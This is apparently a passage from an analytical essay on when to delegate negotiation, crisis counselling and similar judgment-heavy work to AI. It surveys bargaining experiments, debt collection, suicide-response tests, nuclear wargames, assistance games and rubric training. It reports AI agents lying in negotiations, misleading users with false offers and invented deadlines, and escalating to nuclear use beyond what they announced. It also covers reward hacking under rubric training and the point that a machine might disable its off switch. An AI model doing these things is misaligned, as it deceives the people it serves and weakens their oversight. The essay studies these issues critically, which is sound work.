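The scores also don't measure honesty. In matches between models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% when they negotiated over several issues and 50% when they negotiated only over price. Zhu, Cui and colleagues suggest that arguments about price rest mostly on claims nobody can check, such as a rival offer. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to get slightly more of the surplus. Many people would forbid their agent to lie for them, but an agent given only the payoffs has no reason to avoid lying.

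In both studies, the researchers fixed the payoffs beforehand, so the results show who is better at reaching a goal once the value of each outcome has been set. The woman looking for a flat had no fixed values to work from, and her preferences changed as she searched. Zhu, Cui and colleagues leave ambiguous and context-dependent preferences to future work.

### Bargaining for people's own wishes

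Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to real delegation. Sixty-nine of the company's employees each got $100 and an agent based on Claude. Each agent interviewed its owner for less than ten minutes about what to buy and sell, and at what price, then traded with the other agents for a week without checking back. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the actual goods and exchanged them.

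The employees were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. But an agent bought one of them the exact model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste well but didn't know he had one. Anthropic doubts that a person would have made this mistake, and a single question before the purchase would have prevented it.

Satisfaction was also a poor guide to how well an agent had done. In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic gave some people a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the average price was about $20. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus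 and 11 those from Haiku. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Nobody traded without an agent, so the project can't show whether the employees would have done better themselves.

Another experiment asked people what they wanted after they had made a deal. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had pairs of strangers negotiate the sale of a web address. Half of the pairs kept the deal they made. For the others, an AI intermediary did the following:

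1. It read the negotiation and interviewed each side in private.
2. It drafted a new contract from both interviews.
3. It offered the draft to both sides, and the old deal stood unless both accepted.

People can be more open at this stage. A buyer who needs the address for a product launch will hide her deadline while they are negotiating the price, because the seller could use it against her. Once they have agreed on a price, she can mention the deadline, and may find that the seller wants a quick sale too.

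Both sides accepted the new contract in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75, and most additions were terms such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. Average satisfaction was 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for people who kept their first deal.

This is a large change from Inspire, the negotiation website described earlier. Yang and Nyarko cite an analysis in which only 21 of the 163 pairs on Inspire whose deal could be improved did improve it. Inspire suggested improvements after the deal but didn't let people update their preferences at that point. Users of a similar system in the 1990s said that their preferences had shifted during the talks, which made its suggestions unattractive. That makes it more likely that changed preferences explain some of the refusals on Inspire too.

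Newly collected preferences may not fully explain the improvement. The new system spared people from reopening the negotiation, and it mostly added terms that required little sacrifice from either side. The people who kept their first deal had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may come from the attention of being interviewed. The participants were also playing roles, and their interests came largely from their instructions. No human mediator did the same job, so the experiment shows that AI can help here but not that it helps more than a person would.

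An agent can also consult its user during a negotiation, but what it tells her may be false. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations between AI agents, with another AI system playing the user. Some agents got a full written account of the user's wishes, while others had to ask. Those with a user to ask earned 13.7% more on average, but in 14.3% of games the agent misled or pressured its user. One reported an offer of $52 when the real offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal in two minutes unless the user objected, though the game had no time limit.

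The user's wishes never changed in these games. If they could, this misbehaviour would do more damage, because people decide whether they still want a deal based partly on what their agent tells them about it. The payoffs would not reveal the problem, since Pan and colleagues found no correlation between the misbehaviour and the results.

### Debt collection, where the goal was clear and people did better

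The most realistic comparison with human professionals comes from a Chinese lender. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a payment. Some borrowers, chosen at random, got calls from an AI system for the first five days and from people after that. Others heard only from human debt collectors, whose pay depended on results.

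By day 5, the AI had collected less than the human callers, a gap equal to 12% of the overdue debt. After people took over, the gap shrank to 2% by day 10 and 0.8% by day 30, then barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had started with the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each later payment. A first call from an inexperienced human collector did not cause this lasting damage.

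People did better than AI at getting borrowers to repay, because reaching the goal depended on the borrower's cooperation. The popular rule would have favored a machine, since the lender wants its money by a certain date and can check whether it has arrived. In the first call that borrowers answered, the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower when the caller was an AI, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that people may not feel morally obligated to a machine.

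The AI system dates from about 2021, and its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. A current system would surely talk better, but borrowers might not feel any more bound by a promise to it. This matters for crisis work because the stairway model depends on small agreements that lead to larger ones. If people feel less bound by agreements with a machine, the influence step will be weaker however well the machine listens.

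### The cost of an AI label

Some experiments can separate people's objection to AI from how well it performs. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study of sales calls in which an AI system sold loan renewals as well as proficient human callers did. When it began by saying that it was an AI, its success rate fell by 80%.

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used no AI in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*. All 2,234 players were people, but each saw the others in their group labelled "Human" or "AI". Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could agree on a split that left the third with nothing.

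In groups with both labels, players labelled "AI" earned about 18% less per round. Others left them out of agreements slightly more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the agreements that included them. When a player faced one opponent of each kind, the first offer of the round favoured the "human". For example, human-labelled players offered an average of 3.3 points to a "human" and 2.4 to an "AI".

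Some groups read that the AI was acting for a human, but the gap barely changed. It was 14.8 pence a round, compared with 16 pence for an independent AI. So a tenant who sends an AI agent to bargain for her may get a worse lease even if it bargains exactly as she would have. This was a simple online game among Americans, and the penalty may differ where people are used to AI agents. It also may not apply to every role. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, where the AI served both sides, most people accepted its proposals.

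### Advice that people don't follow

If an AI negotiator is unwelcome, it could stay in the background and advise a person. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, tested this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The researchers told each player what each colour was worth to them. Every player took part in three games, with a different kind of optional help in each:

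- **An adviser** suggested a move, which the player could change.
- **A coach** commented on the move the player had planned.
- **A delegate** made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

When players were asked which kind of help they would use again, 44% chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate. But groups with the adviser did no better than groups without AI. Groups with the delegate raised their gains from 54% to about 62% of the maximum, though this increase could be due to chance after correcting for the fact that the researchers tested three kinds of help. All three used the same model. The researchers conclude that players with an adviser often changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to safer trades that looked fair.

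Time pressure may also have made the adviser less effective, because the model used about 10 of the 60 seconds players had per turn. The groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), so players were not randomly assigned to play with or without help. That experiment also found that people and language models behaved differently even when their totals were similar. People made concessions to be fair, while language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers.

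A chip game is very different from a siege, but a police negotiator with a live AI adviser would face the same two difficulties. She has to listen to the barricaded father on the phone, and reading suggestions takes some of her attention away from him. The advice would also help only if she followed it when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. A test of such a tool should therefore compare negotiators with and without it, because even good suggestions may not improve the negotiation.

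Training is easier to arrange because nobody's life depends on a practice conversation. Yang and Nyarko mention tools that let negotiators rehearse difficult conversations with a simulated counterpart. A police department would want to know whether trainees do better with real people afterward, not only whether they enjoy the tools or score better against the simulation. The de-escalation trials in Louisville and Indianapolis set the right standard by counting injuries in real encounters after the training.

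### Judging a reply and holding a conversation

Some tests of AI on suicide risk have a baseline from trained people. The systematic review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* includes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, who gave three models a test used for people who counsel those at risk. Test-takers rate how appropriate possible replies would be in 24 scenarios. The score measures how far their ratings are from those of expert suicidologists, so lower is better.

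| Model | Score | Closest human group |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.7 | Better than trained mental health professionals |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45.7 | Counsellors with a master's degree |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.5 | School staff without training |

The best of these three models, all from 2024, already outscored professionals. But all three rated replies as more appropriate than the experts did, and a model that overrates poor replies may also overrate its own.

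Even a perfect score would show only that a model can tell good replies from bad ones. A counsellor has to produce good replies for an hour, with someone who may be drunk, silent or angry, and has to notice when the risk changes. Judging that risk depends on the earlier conversation, which is missing when a message is scored alone. For example, "I feel calm now, thank you for everything" is reassuring from someone who has just agreed to stay with a friend, but it may be an emergency if the person has spent the past hour saying goodbye.

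*Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem by comparing models' responses to rising suicide risk when they saw only the latest message and when they took part in a real exchange of several turns. The measures included whether the model recognised the risk, asked directly about safety and urged timely help. Other evaluations test only one part of the work. *Between Help and Harm* audited five models' replies to messages from a set of more than 2,000 about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and violent thoughts. *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with experts at assessing suicide risk.

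A fair test of the whole job would assign people who contact a text-based crisis service either to a trained counsellor or to an AI system with a counsellor reading along. Experts would judge the conversations without knowing whether a counsellor or the AI had written the replies, and the service would follow up with the people who made contact. If counsellors handled 95% of conversations safely and the AI 90%, the trial would need about 435 conversations on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A busy crisis line could run a trial that large, but police negotiators probably could not.

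The right human baseline depends on who would otherwise answer. In *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2025) cite the shortage of qualified practitioners as a reason for building such a chatbot. An AI that is somewhat worse than a counsellor would be the wrong choice when a counsellor is free, but it might still save lives if callers would otherwise wait until morning, provided that it doesn't make anyone's condition worse.

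Yang and Nyarko report that some research finds people disclose more when they believe the interviewer is an AI, because they worry less about being judged, while other research finds no difference. So a human listener is not automatically better for tasks in which people reveal their goals only gradually.

### Nuclear crises with no people in them

Simulations are the only safe way to test AI in a crisis between nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival states in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

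At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

Deadlines changed the models' behaviour dramatically:

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Won 6 of 6 | Won 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Won 0 of 4 | Won 6 of 8 |
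| Gemini 3 Flash | Won 1 of 4 | Won 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its rivals learned to ignore its threats, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. Anyone who had tested it only in the open-ended games would have judged it cautious. Other features of the scenarios with deadlines may explain part of the change, but an agent that will have to work under deadlines still needs to be tested under them.

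The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but at middle levels, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced.

These results are alarming, but they don't show that AI would handle a crisis worse than people, because no human leaders played the same games. Payne also told the models what kind of leader they were, including one who took risks, so some of the aggression may come from playing the assigned role. And every game ended with a winner, although both sides can lose in a real nuclear crisis. A model that pursued victory was following the criterion it was given, and that criterion may be wrong.

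According to Payne's summary, an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had also found that several models tended to escalate. Both studies used models that are now old, and the expert comparison was also a game with no lives at risk.

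### Worse, untested or unwelcome

The studies in this table differ in whom they compared with AI and in who decided what counted as success.

| | People on the human side | What counted | Who set the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Property and job bargaining** (Zhu, Cui and colleagues) | Students after a negotiation course | The final deal | The researchers |
| **Revising a deal** (Yang and Nyarko) | No human mediator | Acceptance and satisfaction | The people who made the deal |
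| **Debt collection** (Choi and colleagues) | Working debt collectors | Money repaid over a year | The lender |
| **Suicide-response test** (McBain and colleagues) | Professionals, counsellors and school staff | Ratings of single replies | Expert suicidologists |
| **Nuclear crises** (Payne) | Nobody | Winning the game | The designer |

No row in the table combines trained people, a whole encounter and a goal that could change during it, so these studies can't show whether people or AI do better when goals are unclear.

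Anyone deciding whether to delegate a particular task to AI should ask which objection applies, because each calls for a different response. If AI does worse than the people available, as in the debt calls, the result may change with the next model, so the organisation should record the date of the comparison and plan to repeat it. If the comparison is missing, as it is here for whole crisis negotiations, the organisation has to run a trial or accept that it is guessing.

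If people object to the AI itself, a more capable model may not help. An organisation could hide the fact that it is using AI, and the sales calls suggest that this works, at least until customers find out. Hiding it on a crisis line would be reckless, because a caller who discovers the deception mid-conversation may hang up and not call anyone else.

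## Letting the machine learn the objective instead of fixing it

In most of these comparisons, someone had decided what counted as success before the AI started. The popular rule assumes that a machine needs this. The main reply is that a machine can do without a clear goal if it can work out what someone wants and stay uncertain until it has.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model", in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell thinks this can't work outside the laboratory, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. He proposes machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. These machines would start out uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do.

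### A game in which only one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a mathematical model, now called an *assistance game*. It has two players, a person and a machine:

1. The person knows what she wants. The machine has only a list of possibilities, with a probability for each.
2. Both players act, and each sees what the other does.
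3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on her preferences.
4. The machine uses her actions to update its probabilities, and the game continues.

Because the person and the machine share the same reward, they can both get more of it if she teaches the machine what she values. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. But a robot that took this as a strong preference would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth 0.04 less, but a robot that infers she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

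For years researchers could solve only tiny games of this kind. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Only the player could see the blueprint, and there were more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible designs. The assistant learned from corrections, so when a player removed one misplaced block, it often removed similar ones. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human.

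So a machine can be useful without anyone telling it the goal. However, each player had one blueprint and kept to it.

### Why an uncertain machine asks first

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simpler game to show when a machine should let a person overrule it. The machine is considering an action that is worth some unknown amount *U* to her. It can act at once, stop, or propose the action and wait for her answer. If stopping is worth 0, the expected values are:

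- **Act:** the average of *U*.
- **Stop:** 0.
- **Ask:** the average of *U* when she approves, with 0 whenever she refuses.

A reliable person approves the action when *U* is positive and refuses it when *U* is negative. Asking therefore keeps every gain from acting and replaces every loss with 0, so it can't be worse than either alternative. It is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to both a positive and a negative *U*.

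Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and stopping is worth 0. Asking a reliable person is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action when it is bad.

If she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, she approves 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. With an error rate of *e*, asking is worth 6 − 14*e*, so it is better than stopping if she is wrong less than about 43% of the time.

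This result depends on the machine being uncertain. If it were 90% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 7 and asking would be worth 9 − 11*e*, so it should ask only someone who is wrong less than 18% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board. The car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident machine may treat a competent adult the same way, and a machine with too little confidence gets little done.

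The original game has no penalty for waiting, but high-stakes tasks often do. This penalty is subtracted from the value of asking. For a person who errs 10% of the time, the table shows how large the penalty can get before asking is no longer the best choice.

| Situation | Act | Stop | Ask, before any cost of delay | Asking is best if delay costs less than | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
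| The original example | −2 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | Stop |
| The same, but doing nothing costs 5 | −2 | −5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | Act |
| The machine is 90% sure that the action is good | 7 | 0 | 7.9 | 0.9 | Act |

Time pressure alone doesn't justify acting without permission. In the first row, a machine that can't wait for permission should do nothing unless inaction is worse, as when two aircraft are converging, or it has good reason to be confident. Someone delegating a task should therefore work out beforehand what happens if the machine stops. Stopping is harmless in most contract negotiations, but a man standing on a bridge may jump if the negotiator talking to him falls silent.

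The argument also assumes that the person's answer is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if there were other sources, a machine might have reason to disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

### Feedback, principles and rubrics

To train today's language models for work that nobody can fully specify, developers usually use methods other than assistance games. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preferences and rubrics as the two main kinds of feedback for tasks with no checkable answer. Some developers also write down general principles.

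With *human feedback*, people compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and training then adjusts the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. This can teach a model to be polite or clear without anyone defining either word. But Laidlaw and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer an answer because it misled them. Scoring each answer separately also makes a model less likely to ask what the user meant, since a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer.

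The developer can also train a model on written principles. Anthropic replaced an earlier list of standalone principles for its Claude models with a longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which explains the reasons for its principles so that the models can apply them to situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules", though it accepts that strict rules have advantages, such as making a model more predictable.

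A *rubric* splits quality into criteria that a grader can mark separately. For example, a rubric for a letter to a customer about a late delivery might give 5 points for admitting the delay, 3 for offering a replacement and 2 for not blaming the customer. A letter that admits the delay and doesn't blame the customer, but offers no replacement, gets 7 out of 10. An AI judge usually marks the model's answers, and training raises their average score.

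These methods don't need a complete objective, but feedback and rubrics still give the model a proxy score to maximise.

### What rubric training improves

In some tests, experts have preferred the results of rubric training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained a model to write research plans. Machine-learning experts preferred its plans to those of the untrained model in 70% of comparisons. *RAR^2* (2026) compared two rubric-trained versions of a small model, one trained with a method that accounts for how reliable the rubrics are. In blind comparisons, experts preferred that version's answers on 72 of 100 health questions and 79 of 100 professional questions. This shows that the method of rubric training matters, but the comparison didn't include an untrained model.

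Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a case where training raised a model's score but lowered the quality of its answers. They trained a small model on medical questions with a fairly accurate AI judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with those it gave before training. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it.

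The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because 90% of the weight in the rubrics they examined was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. People can list what a good answer should contain much more easily than all the ways an answer could mislead. The evidence for their explanation is only a correlation, and the judges were AI models rather than doctors.

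A rubric for crisis negotiation could easily have the same imbalance. It could give points for naming an emotion, asking an open question and repeating the man's words, but nobody could list every remark that might frighten him. A model might learn to use all three techniques in every message, which would sound mechanical and leave him no time to speak.

The judges are also imperfect. In *RAR^2*, GPT-6 Astra graded the same answers to professional questions four times, and the total score changed for 24% of them. *RubricBench* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with human preferences only about 85% of the time, even with rubrics written by people. Written criteria may also miss some of what people respond to. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) found a part of human preference that its written criteria could not reproduce, although no subject expert had written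 criteria for the study.

Anyone buying a rubric-trained system for work that depends on judgment should therefore have experts compare its results with the alternative's, without seeing the rubric. But that test wouldn't show what the system does when the user changes their mind.

### A hidden goal that doesn't stay the same

In the original assistance game, the person's preferences are hidden from the machine but "static", meaning they never change. This suits disclosed goals, such as those of the violinist with cancer. She always cared about her hands, so a machine that treats her wishes as uncertain has a reason to ask about them before recommending a drug.

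Learning the objective works much less well when people revise their goals. Suppose a machine is inferring whether the patient wants the longest possible life or the most time at home, and it treats each thing she says as four times as likely under the goal it fits. She makes ten remarks that favour a longer life, then changes her mind and makes three that favour time at home. A machine that assumes a fixed preference cancels the three new remarks against three of the old ones, which leaves seven in favour of a longer life. It puts the odds that she still wants a longer life at 4<sup>7</sup>, or about 16,000 to 1.

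If the machine instead allows a 2% chance that her goal changes between remarks, then after the same three remarks it will put the probability that she now wants time at home at 68%. But this also lets a few careless remarks mislead it, so at 68% it should ask her rather than change the treatment.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows preferences to change in every round, as long as nothing in the game affects how they change. It proves that a person and an assistant can then learn to do, on average, at least about 63% as well as the best fixed pair of strategies would have done.

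The guarantee no longer holds if preferences can change in response to the game. In the simplest case, the person has three possible preferences but only two signals to send. The best fixed strategies would succeed in at least two-thirds of rounds, but an adversary who chooses each new preference after seeing the earlier rounds can limit the players to half, however long they play. Real people don't change their minds to defeat an assistant, so an assistant may do much better than this. But the guarantee still doesn't apply when the conversation itself changes what they want, as it can in bargaining.

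The game also assumes that the person knows what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still makes that assumption. Russell mentions extensions for people who don't know their own preferences and for groups of people, but describes changing preferences as an open problem. The problem is both how to decide for someone whose preferences change and how to avoid giving a machine a reason to change them.

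### Which preferences should count

The earlier example of Bob, whose ratings gave a system an incentive to make him like conspiracy theories, illustrates the second part of the problem. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing which preferences to count and find a flaw in each.

| What determines the reward | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | The system gains by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
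| Preferences at the end | The same, and the person's earlier objections count for nothing |
| Preferences at the start | The system can hold someone to a view they would have outgrown |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | The system gets no credit for helping someone develop better ones |
| Preferences at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often the only permitted choice is to do nothing |
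| Preferences about the next step only | Clickbait still pays, because its costs come later |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Only changes that every possible version of the person would prefer to inaction | Often no such change exists |

Ordinary training on human feedback resembles the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it. This can reward a model for flattering them or hiding its mistakes. The third row still carries risk, though it looks safer. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns at the start what its user, Charlie, wants. If he approves of his unhealthy thoughts at that point, the chatbot may encourage them.

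These simple invented cases show that each approach can fail, but not how often it would in practice. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the system knows exactly how people's preferences will change, so better measurement would not remove the problem.

### When changing someone's mind is the job

A negotiator can't avoid influencing people. The man on the bridge wants to die, and she succeeds if he comes to want to live. If she went by his preferences at the start, she would leave him alone. She would also leave him alone if he had to prefer her help at every point, because he objects to it while he is on the bridge. If she went by his preferences at the end, she could talk him down, but she could also tell him any lie that worked.

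In the remaining row, someone chooses one set of preferences as correct. For suicide, the police and the public have mostly made that choice already, so an AI system replacing the negotiator would not need to infer its objective from the suicidal man.

A bargaining agent has a different problem, because it can influence both the other side and its own client. Suppose a tenant hopes to pay €900 in rent and the landlord wants €1,000. An agent rewarded for the tenant's satisfaction can bargain with the landlord, or it can convince the tenant that €1,000 is a good price, which may be easier. The person delegating can remove that incentive by judging the agent by how the rent compares with that of similar flats, instead of by how pleased the tenant is.

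### Influence and manipulation

Some influence is part of the job, so the person delegating has to decide which kinds to allow. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation. Persuasion can work through reasons that people consciously weigh, while manipulation often works covertly or exploits weaknesses to get past their scrutiny. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) lists three signs of manipulation: hiding the influence, exploiting vulnerabilities, and tailoring the approach to the individual.

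Good crisis negotiation can show all three. The negotiator doesn't explain that her small request prepares for a larger one. The man is exhausted and frightened, and she talks about his daughter because he mentioned her. Few people would object. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats whether manipulation is wrong as a separate question, which depends partly on whether it benefits the person. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that hiddenness alone is an unreliable test, because it includes some legitimate influence and misses some manipulation. Saying "If you jump, your daughter will blame herself forever" hides nothing, but it could still be a cruel way to pressure him.

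*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests asking whose interests the influence serves, and judging it against the person's own goals as well as the designer's. This rules out an agent that frightens a tenant into signing so that it can finish sooner. It doesn't settle the case on the bridge, where the negotiator is trying to change the man's stated goal. Accepting a good purpose as a justification would also excuse too much, since people can defend almost any lie as being for someone's benefit.

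Limiting the amount of influence doesn't work here either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences, compared with how they would have developed otherwise. That cap might suit a shopping assistant, but the negotiator on the bridge wants a large change within an hour.

A better test for this work is whether the influence leaves someone more able to weigh their reasons. Listening to the man until he calms down does that, even if he doesn't recognise the technique. So does telling him that his sister is on her way, if she is. A false deadline leaves him less able to weigh his reasons, because it works only while he doesn't know the truth. The test isn't precise, and officers may sometimes accept a lie to save a hostage, but a person should decide beforehand whether a machine may ever tell one.

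### People face the same problem

Carroll and colleagues point out that human negotiators, therapists and teachers also change what people want, and they have no complete theory of when that is acceptable. People generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways despite this ambiguity, which suggests that AI assistants might too.

Requiring philosophers to agree on whose preferences count before a machine may do such work would rule out people too. Human motives aren't always better. A debt collector paid by results also gains by pressing people too hard, and an estate agent may persuade a buyer to settle for less in order to close a sale.

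But the reply doesn't show that machines will behave acceptably in cases where people do. Training can search through many thousands of conversations for whatever raises a score, including tactics no one intended or would recognise. The system can then use such a tactic on all its users, who may far outnumber the people a dishonest negotiator could mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, in experiments, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as non-experts, and warns that training on user feedback could make them even more persuasive.

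An organisation can reduce the risk by not relying only on the people a system has influenced to judge how well it did. For the man on the bridge, it could check six months later whether he is alive and getting help. It could also have reviewers who never spoke to the system look for false statements and threats in the transcript. His opinion still matters, especially if he objects to how the system treated him.

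## Dividing the task and handing it back when the goal changes

When the goal of a task changes, some parts of the work usually keep the same goal. A client of the law firm may decide halfway through a dispute that she wants an apology instead of money, but she still wants an accurate record of what the other side has said. The firm could have an AI agent keep that record and leave the negotiating to a lawyer.

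### Where to divide a task

Tomašev and colleagues call the splitting rule mentioned earlier "contract-first decomposition". The system keeps splitting work until every piece has a precise check that someone can run, such as an automated test. It also marks some pieces for people, for example because AI is unreliable at them.

When goals can change, the firm also needs to ask whether a piece of work would still be useful after they do. A timeline of the emails between client and supplier is useful whether the client sues, settles or asks for an apology, but a letter demanding $200,000 is useful for only one of these. A lawyer could easily check both against the client's instructions, so verifiability alone wouldn't show this difference.

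Arora and colleagues warn that dividing work among several agents also requires more coordination and creates new ways to fail. In their hospital example, one agent compares medication records, another deals with insurers and appointments, and a third drafts the patient's instructions. If each is right 98% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 94% of the time. Even when all three are right, the patient may go home with nobody to help with her injections, because no agent was assigned to check whether she had help.

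Some tasks lose their purpose when divided. Suppose one agent names the emotion in the barricaded father's last remark, a second chooses a listening technique and a third writes the sentence. A supervisor could confirm that the emotion is plausible, the technique is in the manual and the sentence is polite, and still not know whether the father feels heard. Splitting the work further would produce more checks that miss the same thing.

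It is better to keep such work whole and make one delegate responsible for it. Under the rule from Tomašev and colleagues, that delegate would normally be a person. But giving the conversation to a person doesn't make it easier to verify. The police rely on her record in earlier cases, and they could in principle build a similar record for a machine.

### One barricade incident in six parts

Arora and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take, whatever its instructions. Their hospital agents may read a patient's chart on their own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but may never sign the discharge order. The table applies these tiers to the father who has barricaded himself in with his children.

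| Part | What the AI may do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcription** | Act alone | The right words stay the same whatever the father wants, and the team can replay the recording |
| **Record search** | Act alone, but show the original document | An officer can check whether the record is about him or another man with the same name |
| **Risk flags** | Raise an alarm, but never cancel one | A missed warning could cost a life, and nobody can verify a flag at the time |
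| **Suggested wording** | Propose | The right words depend on what he wants at that moment |
| **Speaking** | Nothing, if a trained negotiator is available | The conversation has to stay whole, and he has to believe the promises |
| **Deciding on entry** | Nothing | Nobody can undo it, and it weighs the lives of the children, the officers and the father against one another |

Even transcription needs some care. "I won't let them go" and "I want to let them go" sound similar on a bad line, and nobody has time to check a whole transcript during a siege. The AI should mark the words it is unsure of so the team can replay just those parts.

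Risk flags can overwhelm a team. Suppose one remark in 200 is a real warning, and the AI catches 95% of warnings but also flags 5% of harmless remarks. It will produce about ten false alarms for every real warning it catches. A team that has dismissed ten false alarms may also dismiss a real warning, so the flags should go to an officer with time to consider each one.

Many police teams seat a second negotiator beside the first to listen and pass notes. The AI could send its suggested wording to the second negotiator, who can discard poor suggestions before they distract the first.

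The case for a human speaker depends on who is available, as it does on a crisis line. A tested AI system that doesn't pretend to be human could be better than 40 minutes of silence. The decision to enter is different, because even a better system would have no authority to choose whose life to put at risk.

### Commanders, negotiators and intent

Police already divide the work of a siege between people. A commander sets the goal and decides whether to use force, while a negotiator talks to the person inside. Trainers say that "negotiators don't command and commanders don't negotiate". This gives the negotiator a truthful reason to delay, since she can tell the father that she has to ask someone else about moving the van. It also means that the person deciding whether to enter hasn't just spent six hours building a relationship with him.

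The arrangement fails if the negotiator and the commander stop sharing information. During the 1993 siege near Waco, Texas, FBI negotiators objected that tactical moves, such as cutting off the electricity after people had come out, undermined their work. An AI system in either role would have the same problem. If it were advising the negotiator, it would need to be told that the power is about to be cut, and the commander would need to hear that the father has started talking about his children in the past tense.

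Armies often delegate more loosely. Under *mission command*, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to seize a bridge to keep enemy reinforcements from crossing a river. If they start crossing at a ford upstream, she can move there without asking, because the purpose is the same, but she can't decide on her own that stopping them no longer matters.

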